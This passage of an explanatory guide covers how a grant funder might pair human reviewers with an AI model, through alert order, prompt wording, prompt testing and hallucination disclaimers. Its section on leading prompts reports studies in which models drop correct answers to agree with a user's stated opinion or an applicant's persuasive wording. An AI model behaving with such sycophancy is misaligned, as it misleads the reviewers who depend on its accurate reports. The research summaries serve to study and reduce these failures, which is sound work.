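If the system alerts the reviewer only when her decision differs from the model's, she decides before she can anchor on its answer, and she spends no time on recommendations that match her own. She still has to read every application, so she does most of the work that writing a view first requires.

Suppose the reviewer alone would be right on 85% of 1,000 applications, the model is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 220 applications, with the model right on 135 and the reviewer right on 85. To do better than the model alone, she would have to settle more than 135 of those disagreements correctly, or about 61%. They would also make the same mistake on another 15 applications, and no alert would appear because they agreed. That number could be much higher if the same confident writing tended to mislead them both.

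She may also start to treat the absence of an alert as approval, and read less carefully because she expects the software to catch her mistakes. Or she may develop *alert fatigue* and dismiss alerts because too many have been unhelpful; in the example, 85 of the 220 would be wrong. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials addressed changes in people's behaviour as they gained experience with an algorithm, so there is little evidence on how the reviewer would treat her hundredth alert. No controlled experiment seems to have compared this sequence with the other three, although Penda Health's system for primary-care clinicians, the subject of *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), works similarly.

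### Easy, hard and contested applications

The funder does not need to use the same sequence for every application. Many easy applications never reach a reviewer, but some do because of a trigger such as a missing document. If the reviewer can look up the answer to a question, such as whether the ethics approval is attached, she can see the recommendation first, with a page reference. Anchoring matters less when she can check the answer in seconds.

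Other easy applications need a human decision because they affect someone's rights. For these, the reviewer should decide from the application alone, then see an alert only if the model's answer differs from hers. If she is right on 95% of these applications and the model on 97%, and their mistakes are independent, she will see an alert on only about 8% of them.

For hard applications, where the model's confidence is low, she should write her view first. The model is more likely to be wrong on these, so anchoring is more dangerous. Delaying the recommendation probably won't reduce accuracy much, since showing people the AI's probability on uncertain cases made no significant difference in the fact-checking experiment described earlier. Choosing this order is still partly a judgment about risk, because the results of Everett's trial slightly favor the opposite order.

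Evidence without a verdict best suits contested applications, which are those that the funder's override rule sends to a second reviewer. These should be few enough to justify the extra time, and the rule already keeps the model's recommendation from the second reviewer. For the arsenic sensor, the second reviewer would see the villages' letter beside the water office's refusal and write her decision before learning what the model or her colleague had recommended.

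## Writing prompts that leave the decision to the reviewer

Whichever order the funder chooses, its prompt determines what the model gives the reviewer. Advice on prompts often mixes the aims of making the model more accurate and leaving the reviewer something to judge, but a prompt can achieve one without the other. If the model returns only "reject", it may be right 95% of the time, but the reviewer can check its answer only by reading the whole application. If it returns a balanced page of evidence that includes two invented quotations, the reviewer has plenty to judge but may judge it wrongly.

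### Advice for officials and for lawyers

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, focuses on the second aim in its June 2026 guidelines for politicians and officials. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, object that many guidelines tell people to check a chatbot's output without specifying what to look for beyond false facts and obvious bias. They imagine an official who asks for the best way to reduce traffic congestion. One answer recommends charging drivers and another recommends more public transport. Both are defensible and would pass a fact-check, but "best" means most efficient in the first answer and fairest in the second.

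Their first principle is to treat every output as a "first draft that reflects choices you didn't make". In their example, an official called Alex lists the groups affected and the likely trade-offs before opening the chatbot. Alex then asks for several ranked solutions from each group's point of view, with sources. Later, Alex asks for criticism of the shortlist from the perspective of commuters and small business owners. For the funder, a summary of the arsenic-sensor application that opens with the sensor's low price already reflects a similar choice, because it puts cost ahead of accuracy.

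The second principle is that users must show how they challenged or accepted the chatbot's choices. One named owner keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the owner accepted or doubted, and which other framings the owner considered, and a different person checks it. In the example, Alex's manager reads the record and suspects that the chatbot had too much influence on the shortlist. That influence would have been hard to detect from the finished brief.

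The third principle is that learning is a shared job. Alex's team reviews six briefs and finds that the chatbot usually started with congestion charges, left out retailers and disability groups unless someone named them, and was quick to claim a consensus. The team notes these patterns in its guidance.

Relativity's aiR for Review helps lawyers by predicting whether documents are relevant to a case. Relativity's *Best practices* mostly serves the first aim. It recommends describing the criteria in plain language as if to a human reviewer, explaining nicknames and internal jargon, and asking whether each criterion will affect the results.

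Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect which documents the model finds. Sexton, in *Relativity aiR for Review*, describes a prompt that asked for "any email" about an issue between two companies. The model missed important messages because the companies had switched from email to letters. In another case, his team deleted its definitions of sensitive personal information, and the model found hundreds more documents of kinds the definitions had left out. These are a practitioner's anecdotes from the vendor's blog, without error rates, but they suggest that a longer prompt is not always better.

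Relativity can compare its model with decisions that people have already made, whereas Helming and Marsh are concerned with questions that have no answer key. The funder has both kinds of question. The prompt should help the model find out whether the sensor team has a permit, since that has a right answer, but leave the reviewer to judge whether a better sensor is worth more than a better seed.

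Helming and Marsh also encourage users to vary their prompts, and they doubt that any single technique can be mandated. The funder can try different prompts during the design stage, but once a round opens, it should use the same prompt for every applicant.

### How a leading prompt produces an echo

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the opinion it is shown. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes the form most harmful to a reviewer: a model that would have answered correctly changes its answer to match the user's opinion. In the models studied, that opinion affected the computation several layers (stages of processing) before the model retrieved an answer. So a leading prompt seems to distort the search for the answer as well as the wording of the reply.

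In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) used about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge to measure how leading questions affect reasoning models. They asked the models about each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. For the funder, the neutral version would be "Does the team have access to wells?" and the most leading would be "Write a report, with references, showing that the team has access to wells."

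The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when set to reason through intermediate steps before answering, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. With the strongest wording, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. Agreement also rose when the claim was true, so a "yes" to a leading prompt is less informative even when it is correct.

A user's opinion alone can sway a model. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models that saw a user's mistaken opinion agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, and the user's stated expertise made little difference. But *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reports a test on medical images in which claiming to be a senior physician was the most effective way for a user to make models abandon a correct answer. A funder that already withholds the reviewer's notes from the model only has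 to leave out her title too.

Questioning the model afterwards is not a reliable check either. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites earlier research in which follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" made models change their answers 46% of the time and reduced performance by 17%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates right-to-wrong changes from wrong-to-right ones, and a reviewer would need to know both rates. If her model abandons 46% of its right answers and 46% of its wrong ones, a change of answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives her no evidence about whether the first answer was right. She may still feel better informed. *SWAY* (2026) cites evidence that sycophantic answers make people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

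The applicant's wording can also influence the model. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds*, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, gave 12 models the same patients and treatment choices with and without a labelled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it. They acknowledged the advertisement in only 29.9% of a subset of written answers. The advertisement mostly failed to sway them when the drug was clearly inferior. Grant applications are also written to persuade, so their wording will probably influence the model most in borderline cases, where either decision would look reasonable.

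### A line of caution in the prompt

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested a simple way to make models less likely to accept false information. They wrote 300 medical queries, each containing one invented detail. Examples include a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a disease called Casper-Lew Syndrome, which one chatbot described as a rare neurological condition with fever and neck stiffness (HealthDay, 2025). The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as real.

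Six models repeated or expanded on medical misinformation from users in 50% to 82.7% of cases, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). The researchers then added a short caution that the information might be inaccurate, telling the model to rely on clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty instead of speculating. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output less random, had no real effect.

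The caution worked even better on a newer model. In the 2025 preprint *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues found that GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o. With one cautionary prompt, the figure fell to 7.67%.

A later study led by Mount Sinai used safety reminders in prepared clinical scenarios. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, and 19 of the models improved. The gain is useful, but most of the potentially harmful choices remained.

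*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classes Omar's 2025 test as unlike real use because it relied on intentional misrepresentation. This objection is weaker for a funder, since applicants have a reason to exaggerate and a few will lie. A better reason not to read too much into the test is that it covered false details in the input, and did not measure whether a caution stops a model from inventing details, such as the forty prototypes that the sensor application never mentioned.

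Reviewers also don't see the caution, which changes only the model's answers, so the funder can't count it as a warning to its staff. With GPT-4o, it would prevent about 30 hallucinations in 100 such cases, but 23 would remain, and reviewers would have no new reason to doubt those answers.

### A poor prompt and its rewrite

Suppose an employee at the funder writes this prompt for the sensor application:

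> You are an expert grant reviewer. This exciting application comes from a leading university. Confirm that its low-cost arsenic sensor is scientifically sound and good value for money. Summarise its strengths, mention any weaknesses, and give a score out of 100 and a final recommendation.

A better version would work for every application in the scheme:

> The attached application is for a grant to test new equipment in the field. A reviewer will decide whether to fund it. Find the evidence she needs.
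>
> Use only the application. It may contain errors, exaggerations or terms that do not exist, so present its statements as the applicant's claims.
>
> Part A. Answer each question "yes", "no" or "not enough information".
>
> 1. Does the team have permission to use its test sites?
> 2. Will the team compare the equipment's results with an established method?
> 3. Does every item in the budget correspond to work in the plan?
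>
> After each answer, copy the passages that support it and any that count against it, word for word, with page numbers. If the answer depends on missing information, name that information.
>
> Part B. The reviewer will judge how much the equipment would improve on what people use now. Copy up to three passages that suggest a large improvement and up to three that suggest a small one, with page numbers. If you find none for either side, write "none found" for that side.
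>
> Return only these answers and passages.

The rewrite drops "exciting", "leading" and "confirm", which signaled the expected answer. It also replaces "scientifically sound" and "good value" with fixed questions, which make applications easier to compare and let the reviewer disagree with one answer without rejecting the whole assessment.

Some evidence suggests that clear questions also improve accuracy. In *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, which tested older open models, vague prompts produced hallucinations 38.3% of the time, compared with 18.1% for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* found few hallucinations when models assessed research papers against explicit criteria, and tentatively attributes this to the structure of the task. But in two instances,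 GPT-5 and a smaller version of it did not mark a criterion as met when all the experts agreed it was. The funder's model might similarly answer "no" to the first question because it doesn't count the letter from two villages as permission. The reviewer can spot this only if the letter appears beside the answer.

Requiring quoted passages also lets ordinary software search the application for each quotation and reject any that isn't there. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system with a similar filter, which blocks any text containing a number that it cannot trace to the input. Such filters limit fabrication but not misinterpretation. A passage about forty prototypes could be genuine and still describe another team's work, so the reviewer has to read the surrounding text. A page number makes this quicker but doesn't guarantee that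 she will do it.

The instruction to use only the application keeps the model from filling gaps with general knowledge. The nearest evidence is in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, where hallucinations affected 19.7% of 213 prescriptions when the model had no reference text and 4.7% when the system supplied that text. Most of the remaining errors involved drug interactions, where the model may still have gone beyond the text.

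A "not enough information" option gives the model an alternative to guessing. Reasoning models may especially need one. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning made models take a side more often, and on claims that were neither clearly true nor clearly false, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell from 25.7% to below 8%. Omar's caution also included an instruction to admit uncertainty, but it was combined with other instructions, so its separate effect is unknown. The funder should count how often the model answers "not enough information". If it does so for half the applications, the application form probably doesn't ask for something the funder needs.

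Asking for passages on both sides makes it harder for the reviewer to see only the case for funding. But it also risks producing invented evidence, because a request for supporting evidence resembles the strongest wording in Sathyanathan's experiment. Those researchers read 240 responses that supported false claims and found invented evidence in about 12% of them, almost always after a request to write something in support of the claim. The rewrite therefore asks for "up to three" passages instead of exactly three, requires exact quotations and allows "none found".

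Finally, the rewrite asks for no score or recommendation, partly so that the reviewer forms her own view, since experiments on giving people evidence without a verdict had mixed results. Asking for ranked options, as Alex does, would not help here, because ranking "fund" against "reject" gives a verdict. The funder still needs a recommendation and a confidence figure for routing and for alerts when the reviewer disagrees. It can get them from a second prompt in a separate session and keep them hidden from her. If one prompt asked for both the passages and the recommendation, the model might choose passages to justify its recommendation.

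For the sensor application, the first answer might be "not enough information", with a reference to the villages' letter on page 12 and a note that no permit is attached. The reviewer would then know to call the water office. The original prompt could easily have produced a score of 84 and a remark about "strong community support".

### Testing the prompt on decided cases

Relativity recommends starting with 50 to 100 documents that people have already coded, including difficult ones. The user compares the model's answers with the human ones, investigates each disagreement, revises the prompt and repeats the process. The user then tests the prompt on a sample of 50 more documents. New cases are important because a prompt revised until it fits 80 applications may fit only those 80.

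The funder can use this method directly for the prompt that produces hidden recommendations. For the evidence prompt, it should measure how many Part A answers are right, how many quotations are exact, and how often the model misses a passage that an expert considers decisive. It should also separately count errors that could change the decision. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested five models on orthodontic questions, many of which named things that do not exist. They found some hallucination in 89.8% of responses, mostly citations they could not verify, but only 13% of responses contained an error that could affect treatment. The models differed widely on the first measure but much less on the second.

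A small test can't show which of two similarly accurate prompts is better. Suppose one prompt gets 90 of 100 old applications right and another gets 87. If only the first is right on six applications and only the second is right on three, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time even if the prompts were equally accurate. A test set with extra cases chosen for their difficulty also can't show how accurate a prompt will be in a normal round.

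The old decisions may be wrong too. If the funder keeps revising its prompt until the model's answers match those of a panel that favoured large universities, the model's answers will favour large universities as well. When the model's answer differs from an old decision, someone should decide the case again from the file without knowing which answer came from the model.

Helming and Marsh suggest a *swap test*, in which the user changes one detail that should not matter and compares the results. The funder could replace a famous university's name with a small college's, or remove a newspaper quotation praising the project. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues did something similar on a large scale when they gave GPT-5 the same 500 emergency cases with 32 different social and demographic labels. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, the model recommended mental-health screening every time. Mount Sinai's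 *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* proposes that hospitals use Omar's invented terms as a stress test. The funder could adapt this by adding a non-existent water-quality standard to 50 old applications and counting how often the model presents it as real.

### Versions and permission to change them

The funder should number each version of the prompt and record its exact wording, the model and its settings, the test results, the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it. Every evidence sheet should carry the version number so that, if an applicant appeals, the funder can check what instructions the model received.

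One named person should own the prompt and another should check changes to it, as Helming and Marsh recommend. The owner can correct unclear wording once the new wording has passed a test. The board should approve any change to the criteria, because it alters what the funder rewards. Reviewers should be able to report problems but not edit the prompt, since an edit that helps with one application could affect hundreds of others.

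The funder should normally not change the prompt during a round. If it finds a serious fault, such as a question that wrongly counts against applicants who don't need permits, it should correct the prompt and run all the applications again, including any already decided. It should also repeat the tests whenever the model changes, even if the prompt does not, because a newer model can accept claims on weaker evidence, as GPT-5 did.

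## What general disclaimers about hallucination do to users' behaviour

A disclaimer is meant to make the reader more careful. It doesn't change the model's answer, as a cautious line in the prompt can. ChatGPT's disclaimer reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The funder could easily add a similar line to its reviewer's screen, but experiments give little reason to expect that she would then catch many more errors.

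### From doubt to a changed decision

Blanchard and colleagues, in their June 2026 review, separate the steps between a warning and a better decision. For the reviewer to override a "fund" that rests on the invented claim about forty prototypes, four things normally have to happen:

1. *Doubt.* She suspects that the claim may be wrong.
2. *Attempted check.* She looks up the article cited for it.
3. *Successful check.* She notices that it concerns a different sensor.
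4. *Changed decision.* She overrides the recommendation.

People sometimes reject an answer without finding anything wrong with it. They can also doubt an answer and follow it anyway.

A disclaimer directly affects only how often a reviewer doubts a recommendation. Suppose that, of 100 wrong recommendations, she doubts 50, checks half of those, finds the error in 60% of the ones she checks, and overrides 80% of the errors she finds, for a total of 12 overrides. If a disclaimer raised the number she doubts to 70 and changed nothing else, she would override about 17. If there were no disclaimer but checking were easy enough that she checked 90% of the recommendations she doubted, she would override about 22.

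Nobody knows the real figures, because few researchers have measured doubt, checking and reliance separately. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, meaning whether the AI's answer affected what people did. Six also examined checking and two examined doubt, but none examined all three. When a warning fails in one of these studies, it is therefore hard to tell which step failed. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

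### Effects on doubt

Most people already know that these systems make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and found that 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, while only 11% found its results very trustworthy. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used LLMs, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% had come across one. That sample came largely through a university and LinkedIn, so it was probably better informed than the public. Still, a disclaimer will at best remind most professional reviewers of something they already know.

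A general disclaimer can have some effect. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were accurate, six contained a subtle invention and six contained an obvious one. For example, one question asked what colour the sun is when seen from space. The accurate answer was white, the subtle invention was a "pale violet hue" and the obvious one was neon green. Half the participants saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." All participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

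| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Inventions detected, no warning | Inventions detected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtle invention | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious invention | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered people's ratings of false answers but not of accurate ones, as a funder would want. This is the most encouraging result for general disclaimers, but people still missed about two thirds of the subtle fabrications, the kind most likely to remain in a grant summary.

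The task also made it easier for people to doubt an answer than it would be at work. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to judge accuracy, whereas a reviewer is deciding on an application and may not be thinking about the summary's accuracy. The closest participants came to making a decision was choosing whether to like, dislike or share each answer. Those who saw the warning disliked more of the false answers than those who didn't, but liked and shared them about as often.

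People can become more suspicious of AI in general without resisting a particular falsehood. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. Participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, arguing that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone, then rated their agreement with statements on the subject and their trust in AI-generated information.

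In the first experiment, one group saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article. It had no significant effect on their trust or on how much the article influenced them, though the evidence for no effect was moderately strong for influence and closer to inconclusive for trust. Another group first read a 174-word passage on why AI systems produce biased or false information. This passage lowered their trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as it did people who had read no warning.

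The second experiment used a longer passage and had a similar result. Trust fell again, but the drop in the article's influence could have been chance. A short correction after the article did reduce its influence significantly. The correction stated that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it described the main criticisms of the theory. Only readers who received both the passage and the correction had views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the misleading claims.

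Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who had become suspicious of AI did not know enough economics to find the flaws in the argument. In Blanchard's terms, they got only as far as doubt. The funder's reviewer could have the same difficulty if she is a chemist and the application depends on the statistics of a field trial.

### Effects on decisions

The trial closest to a professional decision found no effect from a disclaimer. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the screen showed an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half the students saw ChatGPT's disclaimer prominently displayed with this advice. All the students could then change their answer. They changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of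 cases without the disclaimer and 15.9% with it.

The title overstates the evidence. The students gave the advice a weight of 0.15, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it, while the average in earlier research on advice was 0.30. They already relied on ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly reduce their reliance further, which is also how Kıyak and colleagues explain the result. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people who trust a model too much, the people a disclaimer is supposed to help.

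The trial is also imprecise. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved or doubled the odds that a student changed a diagnosis. Each case contained signs of both diagnoses, so neither answer was clearly wrong, and the researchers could measure whether students followed the advice but not whether the warning helped them reject bad advice in particular. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it. This hints at an effect, but the difference just missed statistical significance.

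Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used questions with right answers in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, so they could tell good reliance from bad. They recruited 400 people online for two difficult tasks. One was a pair of multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and the other was to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a photographed jar. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice, and the LSAT advice was right half the time.

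Participants saw the advice in one of four versions. The first was plain. The second added a disclaimer that people should verify the information because the model might not have their full context. The third, *uncertainty highlighting*, used red and pink to mark words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth, the *implicit answer*, gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion themselves. The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

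| Version of the advice | LSAT: followed helpful advice | LSAT: rejected unhelpful advice | Estimates: moved towards helpful advice | Estimates: ignored unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved people's ability to tell helpful advice from unhelpful. The other two mainly made people rely on themselves more, which protected them from bad advice but also seemed to make them follow less of the good advice. The disclaimer was also the only version with which people gained less confidence when they followed bad advice than when they followed good advice.

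On the estimates, no version improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Those who saw the disclaimer gave the advice less weight overall. They were less likely to adopt a bad figure outright. They also seemed less likely to adopt a good one (39%, compared with 47% for plain advice), but that difference could have been due to chance.

Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction on the LSAT to interrupt a habit of accepting the answer. The advice on the jars was longer and more detailed, so some people may have used it as a shortcut while others ignored it. The results may also differ because people could act on the disclaimer only on the LSAT. Someone who doubts an answer to a logic question can reread the argument and look for the gap, but checking an estimate of 700 jellybeans only means looking again at a photograph that hides most of them. If this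 is right, a disclaimer should be more useful for a claim that the reviewer can look up in the application than for a prediction that the sensor will work.

The LSAT result may also be due to chance. The paper reports 12 such comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for their number, and only this one was significant (*p* = 0.04). People's final scores on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between versions.

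Giving people bad advice so often also makes any measure that increases caution look more helpful than it would be with a more accurate model. Suppose the funder's reviewer disagrees with the model on 100 applications and behaves as people did on the LSAT. If the model is right on 50 of them, highlighting raises the number of times she treats its advice correctly from about 55 to 57. If the model is right on 80, highlighting lowers that number from about 62 to 54. The disclaimer would still help in the second case, raising the number from 62 to 68, but only if its effect on the LSAT was real.

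*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues), an earlier classroom study by some of the same researchers, came close to finding an effect. In spring 2024, 199 computer science students in Canada worked on an assignment with a tutor built on GPT-4. They answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For about half of them, every reply from the tutor ended with a reminder to double-check it.

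The question was hard and the tutor often gave poor help, so students lost an average of 0.10 of a mark, out of 1, by revising their answers, but their confidence rose. Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 and the others lost 0.14, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words rather than 22, perhaps because they questioned it more closely.

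The researchers recommend disclaimers as a low-effort way to reduce over-reliance, which goes somewhat further than their data supports. Students who saw reminders seemed to change their answers less, but the difference was not significant. Changing answers less would have helped their marks if the tutor gave poor help, but could have lowered them if the help was good. Some students did not want to have to check the tutor at all. One wanted a guarantee that any mistake copied from the tutor into an exam would count against the tutor.

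### Why the effects are small

Researchers have proposed several reasons why general disclaimers change so little, but have tested few of them directly.

The most basic problem with a general disclaimer is that it does not show which recommendations are wrong. It appears beside every recommendation, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it gives the reviewer no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. It could simply make her override more often. Suppose she goes from overriding 40% of wrong recommendations to 50%, and from 5% of correct ones to 8%. With a model that is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, she would then remove 50 errors and add 72, leaving 122 errors instead of 105.

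A disclaimer can still be useful, though. It may make readers more alert, so that they use what they already know, which would explain why Nahar's participants marked down only the false answers. The experiments also give only indirect evidence that the problem with disclaimers is that they don't say where the errors are. Spearing's correction, which identified the misleading article, worked and the general disclaimer did not, but the two were tested in separate experiments, and the correction was not significantly better than the general passage about AI. Bo's highlighting pointed to particular words but did not help people tell good advice from bad. It may have drawn attention to the wrong words, because a word with a low probability is not necessarily a mistake.

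*Habituation*, the tendency to stop noticing something seen repeatedly, is probably the most popular explanation, but it has hardly been tested. A reviewer with 400 applications would see the same disclaimer 400 times in a round. Nahar's participants saw it 18 times in about 16 minutes, and Bo's online participants answered four questions in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect in longer use, but their study was too short to test this. If people do get used to disclaimers, these short experiments overstate how well a disclaimer would work over a year.

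The exploratory survey in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) cannot support its claim that users habituate to disclaimers. In the survey, 52 people rated short pieces of advice and reported how much a disclaimer had influenced them. The disclaimer's position and prominence made no significant difference to the influence they reported. People who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 from people who had seen one in a banner at the top. Participants evidently could not report how much a disclaimer affected them, so a funder should not evaluate its own disclaimer by asking reviewers how much it influenced them. Todkar also describes a respondent who trusted the AI more because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits, but the evidence for this effect is so far limited to a few comments.

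The time it takes to check an answer may matter more than any of this. ChatGPT displays a notice under its answers instructing users to check, but many people do not have the time. In Kelley's survey, about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they did it at least some of the time. Ryser and colleagues cite two less encouraging surveys, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it and fewer than a third of users checked it regularly.

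None of the disclaimer experiments varied how hard it was to check an answer. Bo and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside sources, so anyone who took the reminder seriously could only reconsider the answer. An experiment could test whether ease of checking matters by giving some reviewers a disclaimer alone and others a disclaimer with a link to the relevant page, but no such comparison seems to exist. Blanchard and colleagues find more reliable effects from features that make checking easier, such as citations to sources.

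Finally, a company may contradict its own disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts the warning usually also promotes the system, and that when a product is described as reliable or vetted, people may treat its output as already checked. US regulators have acted against some of these claims. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, including a $193,000 penalty, for marketing its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without evidence. The funder could make a milder version of this mistake by announcing its model to staff as "validated" and then putting "may contain errors" on every page.

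No experiment in the review tested a disclaimer and marketing together. The nearest evidence, from Spearing's first experiment, goes slightly against the idea. One group read a paragraph that praised AI systems and described the safeguards companies had built into them. This raised neither the group's trust nor the article's influence, but one paragraph is a weak substitute for years of advertising.

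In Kelley's survey, people disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred guidance to check results and give feedback. This is useful for writing a notice that does not annoy reviewers, but the experiments on forcing steps showed that people's preferences are a poor guide to what improves their decisions.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots have largely stopped including disclaimers in answers about health. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. The questions were based on common internet searches about symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5%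 for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

The 2025 figure is an average of four models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%. The 2022 figure is less reliable because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The averages for the years between also combine very different rates. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

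Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not fit their other results. They report that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Even if the three other models from 2025 had given none, the average across the four would be about 10%.

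The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one, so advice to see a doctor did not count. They also accessed the models through APIs, so they would not have recorded a permanent notice on a chatbot's website. A person who asked ChatGPT about a rash in 2025 might have received no disclaimer in the answer but still have seen one at the bottom of the page. No comparable count of 2026 models seems to be available.

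Sharma and colleagues want developers to put a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapt it to the seriousness of the case. Their study measured how often disclaimers appear, not how they affect users, and the experiments above suggest that restoring a fixed sentence would change few decisions. Adapting the warning to the case is a better idea, because the warning would at least vary between answers. The older models did this only in part, giving more disclaimers for images that showed signs of disease. But across all years, only 2.5% of answers about medicines and drug interactions included one, compared with 12.6% of answers about mental health, even though a wrong answer about a drug interaction can be dangerous within hours.

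### What a disclaimer does in court

An organisation may want a disclaimer for legal protection even if nobody reads it. Two well-known cases point in different directions.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct policy was available elsewhere on the website. The decision did not depend on a disclaimer, but its reasoning is awkward for anyone who relies on one, because a disclaimer, much like a correct page elsewhere on the site, leaves customers to check the chatbot's answer themselves.

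In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia court in 2025, warnings about errors helped OpenAI defeat a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely described Walters as accused of embezzlement. The court held that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and his own reasons to doubt it. The journalist had soon established that the accusation was false, and he did not publish it. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered recoverable damages.

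The results differ partly because the claims differ. In a defamation case, it matters whether the reader understood the words as a statement of fact, and a warning is directly relevant to that. Air Canada's passenger had relied on the company's description of its own policy, which he had good reason to expect it to know. The funder would be closer to Air Canada's position if a chatbot on its website gave the sensor team the wrong deadline. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere, and a court could still rule for either side if a customer relied on an answer despite a prominent disclaimer.

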